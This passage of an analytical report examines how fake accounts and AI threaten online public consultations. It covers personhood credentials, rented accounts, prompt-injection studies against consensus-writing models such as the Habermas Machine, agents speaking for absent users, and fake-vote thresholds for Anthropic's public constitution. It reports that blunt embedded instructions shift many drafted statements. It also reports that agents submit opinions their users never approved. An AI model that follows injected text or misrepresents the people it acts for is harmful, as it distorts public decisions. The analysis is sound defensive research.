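Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have great power over who can take part online, and people who distrusted it would have no alternative. Having several issuers loosens the limit, however. If a consultation accepts credentials from three issuers, one person can hold three accounts, and nineteen accounts require only seven people. Adler and colleagues accept this because three accounts per person do far less harm than a hundred. They also suggest accepting issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

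Lost phones create a similar problem. If the issuer has no record of which key belongs to whom, it cannot cancel the old key when somebody asks for a replacement, so a person who falsely reports a lost phone ends up with two working credentials. If the issuer does keep a record, it holds the kind of information that the design was supposed to avoid storing. Short expiry dates are a compromise. The extra credential soon stops working, but honest holders have to renew more often.

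The scheme depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and Adler and colleagues said it could do neither. Enrolment in person is still a serious obstacle for software. Whether the cryptography holds depends on the mathematics an issuer chooses, so a scheme meant to last needs a way to replace that mathematics.

### World ID and the price of an iris

World ID is the largest attempt to give people something like a personhood credential. Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, led its development. Several of the credentials proposal's authors also worked at OpenAI, and they thank a Tools for Humanity employee for explaining how such systems work, though they say the paper endorses no particular system.

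To enrol, a person visits an "orb", a device roughly the size of a football. According to World's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the orb photographs the person's eyes and face, checks that they are a real human, and turns the iris images into a code that shows whether they have enrolled before. It then encrypts the images, sends them to the person's phone and deletes its own copies.

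The main dispute is over what happens to the iris code. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the system has no central database of individuals and encrypts their identities so that the company cannot read them. World's product chief, Tiago Sada, says that "everything is open source and auditable". *Sam Altman wants your eyeball* (Privacy Guides, 2025) argues that even if World keeps no images, it still stores and processes data derived from them, which thieves could steal. Privacy Guides is right that some record must survive, because otherwise the orb could not recognise someone it had already scanned. Encryption can make that record much less useful to a thief, but people cannot change their irises if the data leaks.

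Regulators in many countries have objected to World. In November 2025 Thai authorities ordered World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and suspend its operations, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*. IAPP's *Sam Altman, Alex Blania discuss Tools for Humanity's biometric technology* lists investigations in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain. Some governments have lifted earlier restrictions.

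An order to delete records protects the people in them, but it also weakens the duplicate check. Once World has deleted someone's iris code, an orb has nothing to compare that person's eyes with. Unless World also cancels the old credential, the person can enrol again and hold two credentials.

Too few people currently have a World ID for most conveners to require one. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Even if all 1.1 million live in the United States or Canada, they make up fewer than three in every thousand people there. At that rate, an American Polis conversation with 332 participants, the median in Gelauff's collection, might have been left with one participant if it had admitted only people who already had a World ID.

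World originally aimed for a billion people. *Точна причина невідома* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that World's developer began laying off staff in June 2026, after losing its heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy. But more companies are adopting its technology. In October, World announced that these included Zoom and several financial firms, among them Bain Capital. Those firms will keep orbs in their offices to enrol staff. A city council could do the same for residents at a town hall.

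### Verified accounts for sale

World pays people to enrol. In São Paulo, at least 400,000 residents had their irises scanned between November 2024 and February 2025 for about 600 reais ($105) each in cryptocurrency, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025). Payment attracts people who have no interest in the credential and may be willing to sell it.

In May 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relayed a Chinese report that traders were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30, but did not establish whether the scans were genuine. Worldcoin said it had no problem with black-market iris scans but had found several hundred cases of fraud. According to its statement, reproduced in Cryptonewz (2023), outsiders had given people incentives to enrol and then had the verified ID sent to a "third party's World App rather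 than their own".

The next year in Singapore, Straits Times reporters watched an agent guide migrant workers through the process (*Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*). One worker said that each received about $45 in cash. Someone evidently thought it worthwhile to pay strangers to create accounts, though this does not prove that the agent went on to use them. In 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT argued that the trade in verified accounts had weakened the project's purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

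At $30 each, 1,000 World IDs would cost $30,000, more than a hundred times as much as 1,000 American phone verifications. The cost today could be higher if World has made transfers harder since 2023. It could also be lower, because whoever controls the app may also collect the cryptocurrency, which could repay part of the price.

Another drawback of World ID for public consultations is that an iris scan does not show where a person lives. An operator in Ohio could buy credentials in Cambodia and use them in a consultation about Los Angeles, unless the convener checked residence separately.

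### Passports and the European wallet

Governments know who their citizens are, so a credential built on state identity can also show who belongs to the public being consulted. But state identity is not anonymous by default. Estonia's electronic identity card, for example, is designed to show which cardholder signed a contract.

Modern passports offer a way around this, because they contain a chip with the holder's details and the issuing state's digital signature. Adler and colleagues point to projects that combine this signature with zero-knowledge proofs. A phone reads the chip and proves that a particular government signed the details on it, without revealing those details. The phone could also prove that the holder is an adult citizen, and compute a code for the duplicate check. A convener could accept such proofs without an agreement with the government, because the means of checking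 the signatures follow an international standard.

The duplicate check is hard to get right. If the phone computes the code from the passport number, a citizen who renews the passport during a long consultation gets a second vote, and so does a citizen with two passports. If it uses the name and date of birth instead, two people who share both will count as one.

Using passport data also creates a privacy problem, because the issuing state has a copy of what is on the chip, whereas in the design described earlier only the holder's phone has the secret key. If the code depends only on the chip's data, officials could compute it for every citizen and look for matches in the published votes. Adding a secret stored on the phone would prevent this, but the system would then have to stop the holder from creating a second secret and joining again.

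To get 1,000 such accounts, an operator would need access to 1,000 passports, if only for a minute each. Most people would hesitate to hand theirs to a stranger for a few dollars. But employers, travel agencies and hotels handle many passports, and they might be able to scan the chips unless the app also compares the holder's face with the photo on the chip.

The European Union's more general plan is a digital identity wallet, a phone app that stores officially certified details and can share only those a service needs, such as the holder's age or place of residence. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer the wallet within 24 months of the first technical rules taking effect, or by late December 2026. Conveners will still have to wait until most residents have installed it before relying on it.

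The regulation makes the wallet voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who do not use it. A public consultation would therefore have to offer another way to join, and someone running fake accounts would choose the cheapest option. If residents could join with either the wallet or a text message, a fake account would cost no more than the text message.

Small details can also undo the anonymity of a digital identity. Adler and colleagues mention that its period of validity could help services link one person's visits. Each extra fact a convener asks for also reduces the number of people a participant could be. A city may have hundreds of thousands of adult residents, but a requirement to be under 25 and live in a particular village might leave only six people.

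Requiring state-issued ID excludes people who don't have it. About 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to keep theirs. Even in rich countries, a city that accepted only passports would exclude foreign residents whose nationality doesn't qualify and citizens who never travel. These people may well hold different opinions from other residents, so excluding them could remove a whole opinion group from a Polis map.

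### Lending a credential

All these checks establish that a person exists, but not that this person did the thinking. Someone can verify an account and then hand it to an operator, or leave every vote to a chatbot. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use their credentials without limit. People there would pass the check on behalf of bots, just as low-paid workers now solve website puzzles for a fraction of a cent each. World offers a tool, AgentKit, that lets verified people delegate their credentials to AI agents, though its purpose is to show that a real person authorised a purchase or a booking.

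Adler and colleagues reply that a credential still limits each person to one account, so an operator who wants a thousand accounts for an AI needs a thousand people willing to hand theirs over. If the convener bans one of them for cheating, the ban lasts, because that person's credential produces the same code on the next attempt. With phone verification, by contrast, a banned operator who has a SIM farm can return with a new number for a few cents.

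The cap works very well against floods. Whoever sent the 90,835 rejected responses to the British vaping consultation would have needed that many real people, or about $2.7 million to buy their credentials at $30 each. The cap works much less well against the small, carefully placed groups that can distort a cross-group measure. Nineteen credentials would cost $570, and ten, which would be enough to change the outcome of many borderline notes on Community Notes, would cost $300.

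Low turnout adds to the problem, because credentials cap participation at the number of people eligible to take part, which is far larger than the number who do. If all 100,000 adults in a town have a credential and 332 take part in a consultation, 99,668 credentials go unused. Their owners lose nothing they care about by lending them, so an attacker may be able to rent them cheaply.

A convener can deal with this by combining credentials with a random draw. If the town invites 1,000 of its 100,000 adults, an operator who has already rented 1,000 credentials for $30,000 can expect only about ten invitations. An operator who waits for the draw has to find out who was chosen and approach them one by one, and some of them may report it. (As in the Taiwanese example, the operator's share of actual participants would be higher if most of the other invitees did not respond.)

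Renting also requires many people to keep a secret, unlike inventing accounts. The risk of exposure probably deters a company or a campaign more than the price does. It deters a foreign government less, since exposure would do it little harm.

The cap does not help when many verified people independently ask the same AI model how to vote. Each person uses their own account and stays within the limit, but their votes may all reflect that model's tendencies. Forbidding all AI help would still be a mistake because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, openly disclosed tools could help people who lack time or fluency in the language to take part. An identity check cannot distinguish someone who uses a chatbot to understand a statement from someone who lets it choose the answer, and the same is true of AI representatives that people authorise to speak for them.

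### Anonymity and the case for checking

The United States Supreme Court defended anonymous speech in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, calling it "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Privacy Guides objects to collecting biometric data at all, because of what thieves could do with it. In *Paying for iris scans AI fueled surveillance harms*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, warns more broadly that the AI race gives companies new reasons to buy personal data, sometimes directly from the people it describes. *Worldcoin*, an article in the newsletter Citation Needed, objects to the scale of World's ambitions, which include supporting "global democratic processes".

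That last objection matters particularly for consultations, because if a government accepts only one company's credential, that company in practice decides who can take part. It could refuse people, close down or, as in Thailand, have to stop operating while a consultation is under way.

In the orb's defense, Altman told a privacy conference in 2025 that people need time to become comfortable with new technology, and Sada compares it to Apple's fingerprint reader, which also took time to gain trust. The comparison is weak, because a fingerprint that unlocks a phone does not have to be compared with anyone else's.

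Adler and colleagues argue more convincingly that credentials could keep institutions from demanding full identification from everybody if fake accounts overwhelm online services. Whether a credential helps or harms privacy therefore depends on what it replaces. A town that now asks for a photo of a driving licence would learn less about its residents if it switched to credentials, while a town that now uses an open link would be asking for proof that residents don't currently have to give.

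They also concede much of the critics' case. People may stay silent if they believe somebody can trace their words, even when nobody can. Others may dismiss anyone who declines to verify, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Their paper leaves open how ordinary users can confirm that an issuer keeps its promises. Publishing the code, as World does, helps experts check this, but not an ordinary resident who has to scan a passport before criticising the mayor.

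Such fears would distort the result as well as harm the people who have them. An opinion group becomes easier to capture when its members refuse verification, just as it does when they decline an invitation.

A convener can reduce the damage by letting unverified people vote too and calculating the result with and without them. If the same statements rank highest in both results, the identity check made no difference. If they differ, the convener knows that the unverified votes affect the result, but not whether they came from fakes or from real people wary of the check.

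A local consultation could also verify participants without cryptography. Library staff could check that a visitor lives in the town, tick their name off a list, and let them draw a sealed envelope containing a single-use code. Neither the staff nor the convener would know who had which code. People could still sell their envelopes, and those who cannot travel would need another arrangement, but nobody would have to trust an app or have their eyes scanned.

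## When language models write the consensus or speak for people

An identity check can limit each person to one account, but it can't control what that person writes. On newer platforms, a language model reads the participants' texts and drafts the statement they are supposed to agree on, so one participant with a genuine account can submit text aimed at the model instead of at the other participants. Some platforms also admit AI agents that speak for people who have authorised them, so a convener there can't assume that every AI participant is fake.

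### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which its developers presented in *Science* in 2024. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of democratic discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works. Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Then:

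1. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements from all the paragraphs.
2. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's paragraph.
3. The software combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading candidates.
4. The participants rank these themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

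One question takes about 15 minutes. More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the machine's success to the predicted election.

The election also offers some protection, because each paragraph produces only one predicted ballot. But the drafting model reads all the paragraphs together, so a participant who can steer it may influence every candidate.

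Participants may gain extra influence just by writing critiques. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion, but the revised ones gave minorities more than their share. A lone dissenter in a group of five, or someone posing as one, might therefore get more than a fifth of the influence.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, which Habermas did not think should be organised around reaching agreement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. False claims in a participant's paragraph can therefore reach the drafting model unchecked.

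### One hostile text in a small group

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow it as an instruction. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injections on opinions that British participants had written for the Habermas Machine research. The doctoral dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) extended the work from three language models to seven, all fairly small, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano.

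The tests used 62 yes-or-no policy questions. For each question, a model drafted a statement from a group's three to six original opinions, then drafted another after the researchers replaced one opinion with an attack. A classifier judged whether each statement favoured the policy, opposed it or was ambiguous. The researchers kept only cases in which the original statement matched the group's majority.

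| Original statement | Direction of the attack | Statements that moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | In favour | 79.2% |
| Opposed | In favour | 58.0% |
| Ambiguous | Against | 49.2% |
| In favour | Against | 35.3% |

The most effective texts were blunt instructions to the model and claims that no agreement was possible. In the three-model version of the study, these changed 35–52% of statements, while emotional appeals and invented statistics changed 25–32%. The models seem vulnerable more because they have difficulty telling a participant's contribution from the convener's instructions than because they are open to persuasion. Claiming that agreement is impossible serves the same purpose as blocking a statement on Polis, because it hides common ground without persuading anyone.

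The policy area made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. With Llama, success rates in most of the eight areas were between 26% and 39%. Political direction mattered more. Attacks that favoured the positions of the Conservatives, Reform UK and unionist parties changed more statements than attacks that favoured left-wing, pro-independence parties. This may partly reflect the groups' starting positions, because an attack can't change a statement that already supports the position the attack favours.

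The percentages in the table probably overstate what the attack texts achieved. Overwriting an opinion removes an honest participant and adds an apparent supporter of one side. If a group has two people in favour, two against and one unsure, replacing an opponent with an ordinary supporter would tip the balance even without an attack text.

The models were also unreliable without any attack. Gudiño and colleagues found that 63% of Llama's statements did not match the group's overall position. The researchers kept only cases in which the first draft was right. Some of those were probably right by luck, and a second draft would often have been wrong even without an attack.

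Even so, the direction of the attack clearly mattered. When the attack was in favour, 79.2% of the ambiguous statements ended up in favour, compared with at most 50.8% when it was against (49.2% ended up opposed). Assuming the two sets of statements were similar, reversing the direction of one text therefore changed the outcome in at least 28% of cases. Replacing an ordinary opponent with an ordinary supporter would also produce some of that difference.

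None of these statements went through the Habermas Machine's predicted election or a vote by real people. If four out of five participants oppose a policy, they will probably reject a statement that endorses it. They would find it harder to reject a false claim that the group cannot agree, especially in a large consultation where nobody has read everyone else's contribution. The results also come from small models, so they do not show how well the strongest current models would resist.

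### Removing the attack does not remove the error

Gudiño-Rosero tested several defences on Llama 3.1 8B, adding them one at a time.

| Defence | Statements with the wrong stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Software also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

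The detector flagged 99.3% of the attack texts and none of the genuine opinions, but 47.7% of the statements were still wrong after the flagged texts were removed. Since almost no hostile text remained, the errors probably arose because the model is bad at working out what the majority thinks, which would also explain why training it to count helped most. Giving an untrained model a calculator for the count reduced the error rate to 29.6%, so a convener could gain a lot by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software.

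Even without an attack, the full defence changed the stance of about 15% of statements, and it loses some nuance by reducing opinions to lists. Gudiño and colleagues had earlier reported attack success rates close to zero with a similar defence, but that result excluded ambiguous statements, whose stance is easiest to change.

The detector's 99.3% is also unlikely to hold against a determined attacker. Gudiño-Rosero warns that people can study any published detector and practise until their texts get past it. The experiments did not test attackers who adapted this way, or attacks that look like computer code instead of ordinary language.

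An attack of the kind tested here stays in the record, where a moderator can read it and see what its writer was trying to do. Conveners don't have this advantage with fake votes, because a fake "agree" vote looks the same as a real one.

### How many people one text can outweigh

In the 100-voter example, an operator needed nineteen accounts to capture camp B. Here a single participant was sometimes enough, partly because even an ordinary vote counts for a lot in a group of five.

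Gudiño and colleagues also tested larger groups, using 5 to 40 texts by candidates for the Swiss parliament. The success rate of a single attack stayed above zero with more than 30 contributors. So the problem does not disappear in larger groups, but the evidence for it there is much weaker than in small ones.

A large consultation might still consist of many small groups. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. They suggest this because people can check a statement drawn from ten opinions much more easily than one drawn from a thousand.

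If each stage adopts the position that most of its inputs support, an operator needs six of the ten clusters, six tables in each of those and, if relying on votes, six people at each of those tables. That makes 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 accounts, compared with 501 for a majority of all residents. If a single hostile text can capture a table, the operator needs only one account per table, or 36 in total.

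| Method | Accounts needed among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Outvote everyone in one count | 501 |
| Outvote people at selected tables | 216 |
| Capture each selected table with one text | 36 |

These are minimum numbers for an operator who can choose where the accounts sit. Random seating would raise the two lower figures. The last row also assumes that nobody at a captured table objects to its statement. If participants had to approve their table's statement before it moved up, an operator would usually have to persuade or outvote them, and would lose most of the advantage of attacking the model.

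### Agents for absent people

Participants can provide that check only if they read the statement themselves. Habermolt, a public website, lets AI agents take part while their users are away. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *Habermolt* that the site had hosted 140 deliberations by May 2026, with 159 agents contributing 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its user and saves notes on what it learns. It can then regularly check for open deliberations, join those where it judges its notes sufficient, and submit an opinion. The agents also write candidate consensus statements and rank them. Users don't have to approve any of this beforehand, and they may not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. They can correct an agent's contributions later, and a weekly email invites them to review one.

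Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may not have looked at it.

The agents may not express individual views. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same in content. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on their own systems produced opinions that were just as similar.

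The comparison includes only 33 opinions that followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may differ from other users. Still, it suggests that agents with little information fall back on what language models tend to say about a subject. On a consensus-finding platform, this would look like agreement between people, even if no operator had coordinated the agents.

Even random errors can make opposing groups seem to agree more than they do. In an experiment with Brazilian voters that Gudiño-Rosero describes, language models correctly predicted which of two policies a person preferred about 70–77% of the time. Suppose agents voted for everyone in the 100-voter example and got a random quarter of the votes wrong. In camp B, support for the first statement would rise from 0% to 25%, while support for the second would fall from 60% to 55%. The second statement would still rank higher,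 but the first would seem to have some support in both camps. The Brazilian predictions were also more accurate for younger, liberal and college-educated people, so error rates would differ between groups.

Agents may also let prompt injection affect more of a deliberation. Habermolt's agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation before they write or rank statements. An opinion containing a hidden instruction could therefore influence both the wording of the statement and how other people's agents vote. When people vote themselves, an instruction to a language model does not affect their ballots. Low and colleagues did not test this risk, but it follows from the design.

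### Arguing over an AI safety budget

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have studied a more controlled form of delegation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a group of five agents. Another AI, the Policy Writer, revises the group's policy after each round.

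The researchers first had agents draft rules for AI swarms on behalf of people invented by a language model. In all 1,000 deliberations, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity. The researchers wanted a task with lasting disagreement, so they had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for the others. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were personal consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and people's ownership of their data.

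The main simulation had 5,947 deliberations, again with invented people. Anthis and colleagues measured influence by comparing the budget a person wanted with the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences across the four priorities

If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

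Agents had more influence when they spoke later in a round or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerated numbers gave agents less influence than honest ones. It made no difference whether an agent used logical arguments or personal stories. Of the five underlying models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

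In a parallel experiment that used only Google's Gemini models, a person's preferred budget was 75.0% similar to the one their own group adopted and 68.8% similar to those adopted by other groups on the same topic. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised this similarity by about 6.2 percentage points.

| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 points |
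| One step less cooperative, on a ten-step scale | 0.34 points |
| Speaking one place later | 0.44 points |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.45 points |

Each effect is small, but a participant can combine them. Going from 5 to 100 words adds about 3.4 points, and going from the most to the least cooperative setting adds 3.1. Including numerical preferences brings the total to about 8.9 points, if the effects add up. Someone who instructs their agent well could therefore gain a larger advantage over someone who instructs theirs badly than the average person gained from being represented at all. Limiting message length and randomising the speaking order would remove part of this advantage, but an organiser can't easily stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn.

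### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, publishing their hypotheses beforehand. Each of the 746 Americans they recruited through Prolific tried three ways of setting a budget.

| Method | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| Being represented by an agent | 6.9 |
| Being interviewed by a single AI that then wrote the policy | 6.1 |

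Participants liked having an agent better than giving their views to a single AI, but most preferred to take part themselves. They rated direct participation and agents about equally fair. They generally felt their agents had represented them accurately, though one complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

The paper reports that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, as measured by a separate questionnaire. On the scale in the table, the agents recovered a little over half of the gap.

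"Direct" participation meant joining four AI agents and no other humans. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, which the study did not include. The study therefore supports agents as an improvement on consulting a single AI, but does not show that people would accept them in place of a citizens' assembly.

People with less cooperative agents liked being represented, relative to taking part directly, more than other people did. Less cooperative agents also gained more influence in the simulations, so users have two reasons to choose one. If everybody did so, the advantage might cancel out, but the agents would compromise less. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

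### Fake or delegated

The experiments gave each person one agent. Anthis and colleagues recognise that a real system would have to decide how many agents take part and whom they represent, but they did not test what one person could do with several agents in the same group. Without a limit on agents per person, an operator could mount a Sybil attack in which every participant is openly an AI, by inventing a different user for each agent and having a language model answer the interview questions as that user.

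Personhood credentials could tie each agent to one real person, but that person might not have agreed to what the agent said, or even know about it. Several cases from this and earlier sections fall between an honest delegate and a complete fake.

| Participant | Is there a real person? | Did the person agree to it? | Does it express the person's views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented persona run by an operator | No | – | – |
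| An email in a resident's name, sent without consent | Yes | No | Only by chance |
| An account that someone has rented out | Yes | Yes, for money | Only by chance |
| An agent that joins a discussion using old notes | Yes | Only in general | Perhaps |
| An agent that first interviews the person on the topic | Yes | Yes | Probably |

All five can look the same on the platform, as an account submitting AI-written text. Once a platform allows delegated agents, detecting AI no longer identifies fake participants, so the convener has to check identity and consent instead. An operator's agents also no longer need to pass for human.

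Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort results while creating "the appearance of broad participation". This can happen even when every user is real, has only one agent and doesn't intend to deceive. A convener would be wrong to count Habermolt's 2,404 opinions as 2,404 considered judgements, even if every user was genuine.

The safest rule would be to treat an agent's contribution as a draft until the person confirms it. Silence should not count as approval, because few Habermolt users ever corrected anything. The convener could also publish the result with and without unconfirmed contributions, as it could for unverified voters. Confirmation would take some of the time that delegation is meant to save, but reading a short statement and pressing a button is still much quicker than joining the discussion.

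## Public input on how AI models should behave

AI companies have started asking the public how their models should behave, in one case with the same software that cities use to consult residents. Fake participants who distort a city's consultation may lead it to adopt one bad policy, whereas distorted rules for a language model could affect everyone who uses it. The company might also believe that the public had asked for those rules.

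In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-documented exercise of this kind with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give society a say in AI development. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe gathering principles from the public and training a model on them, which they believe nobody had done before.

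### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A model drafts two answers to a prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes such answers more likely. Anthropic's staff had compiled the company's existing constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the experiment, members of the public wrote statements and voted on them in Polis, and the researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into principles.

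| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 |
| Statements they submitted | 1,127 |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 |
| Votes | 38,252 |
| Distinct ideas the researchers kept | 95 |
| Principles after merging and rewording | 75 |

Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They then ranked all the statements by group-informed consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 ideas, the number they had counted in the existing constitution. The lowest score they included was 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement needed about 85% agreement in each.

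*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls this a kind of majority rule. Approval required well over a simple majority, but the others could still overrule a minority of up to about 15% in each group if that minority was too scattered to form its own group.

### Two questions at the door

PureSpectrum, a survey company, supplied a sample of American adults representative by age, gender, income and region. Two multiple-choice questions asked which topics they had recently discussed with friends or family and which they had read about. Only people who chose generative AI in both could take part. The researchers added these questions because pilot runs without them had attracted more spam.

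The questions selected people who were interested in AI but did not check whether they were human. A program like the one Westwood later built could have passed. If the form allowed several answers, so could anyone who ticked every box. Huang and colleagues describe no checks of their own for duplicate or automated participants, although PureSpectrum may have run some.

Some of the paper's figures don't add up. It reports 1,002 participants, but its two opinion groups contain 1,094. It also reports an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average 38. Both figures would make sense if Polis had recorded roughly 1,100 participants. Some people may have returned and been counted again, and nothing suggests manipulation. Still, these extra records, about 90 in all, are more than an operator would have needed to make some of the changes estimated below.

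### How many fakes a principle could withstand

The paper's numbers are enough for a rough estimate. Spread evenly over 275 statements, 38,252 votes make about 139 per statement. If both groups voted at the same rate, about 90 of those came from the larger group and 49 from the smaller one. Suppose that fake accounts reject one statement, that they vote unremarkably on everything else, and that the groups and the cut-off stay as they were. With Polis's usual smoothing, the number of fakes needed to remove the statement is the next whole number above:

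(real votes in the group they join + 2) × (the statement's score / 0.723 − 1)

For a statement with a score of 0.90 and fakes in the smaller group, the number needed is 51 × 0.245, or 12.5, so thirteen fakes would be enough. The last two rows of the table show how many fakes would have to agree with a statement to raise it to the cut-off.

| Change to the constitution | Score before | Fakes needed in the smaller group | Fakes needed in the larger group |
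|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a statement just above the cut-off | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| Remove a popular statement | 0.80 | 6 | 10 |
| Remove a very popular statement | 0.90 | 13 | 23 |
| Remove the most popular statement of all | 0.96 | 17 | 31 |
| Add the median statement, equally popular in both groups | 0.70 | 11 | 19 |
| Add a statement with 95% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller | 0.48 | 56 | Impossible |

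A few fake accounts can remove a principle, and it doesn't matter much which group they join. Adding a contested principle takes many more, and all of them must pass as members of the group that supports it less. Two of the researchers' 21 opening statements were contested principles. One put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, the other did the reverse, and both were left out because the groups disagreed about them.

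Small shifts in scores could also change which statements passed the cut-off. The median score was 0.70, so nearly half of the statements passed and many others probably came close.

The estimate assumes that every fake account votes on the target statement. An account that stopped at 38 votes to blend in would have only about a one in seven chance of seeing it. Removing the very popular statement would then take about 94 accounts instead of 13, and adding the contested one would take about 400. But some of the 38,252 votes may have gone to statements that moderators later rejected. If so, each surviving statement had fewer real votes, and an operator would have needed fewer fake accounts.

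Fake participants could have done more damage if Polis had put them in a third group. Ten fakes that rejected a few targeted statements and agreed with everything else would have cut each target's score to a twelfth, enough to eliminate any statement, and left the other scores almost unchanged. But it isn't clear that Polis would have separated ten accounts from a thousand, and the researchers, who published a chart of the groups, would probably have noticed a group of ten.

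### What the editors could catch

Anyone trying to insert a principle also had to get it past the researchers, who rejected about three quarters of the submitted statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they thought the training could not achieve. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An obviously self-serving rule, such as that the model should recommend a certain company's products, would have had little chance of being accepted.

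A harmless-sounding rule would have had a much better chance of getting through than an openly harmful one. The researchers changed the wording as little as they could, to avoid putting words in the public's mouth, and some odd principles got through. Three of these, all written by real people as far as anyone knows, ask for the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", the one that is "more convenient", and responses that go along with questions "without filter". The last might favour giving dangerous instructions to a user who asks for them.

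Editors are much less able to notice a missing principle. They work on the statements that reach them, and a statement that fake participants have voted down just looks unpopular.

Repetition gives the most common ideas some protection. Six of the successful statements dealt with harm to people, and the researchers merged them into three. To remove that idea, an operator would have had to get all six rejected, and related principles about violence and abuse would still have remained. A less common idea, such as making answers accessible to people with disabilities, appeared in fewer statements and so had less protection. But accounts that vote on everything can reject six statements as easily as one, so repetition protects an idea only against an operator whose accounts vote as little as real people do.

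The researchers' own decisions could have changed the list more than most of these attacks. They considered matching the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution instead of the number of ideas, which would have produced 58 principles instead of 75. Huang and colleagues disclose the points at which they had to use their judgement. "The public's constitution" therefore partly reflected their choices, even if every participant was genuine.

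### From a principle to a model

If the judge used all 75 principles equally often, each would have guided little more than 1% of its comparisons. The public also had no say over the rest of the training. As a baseline, the researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's existing constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data that taught both models to be helpful.

One principle can still have a visible effect. The public constitution includes a principle favoring the "least scary" response. When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution declined, while the other model began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. The researchers attribute the difference to that principle, which seems plausible, though a single pair of answers is weak evidence. A principle added by an operator could work in the same way.

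The evaluation would probably not have exposed such a change.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by raters | 6 | 8 |

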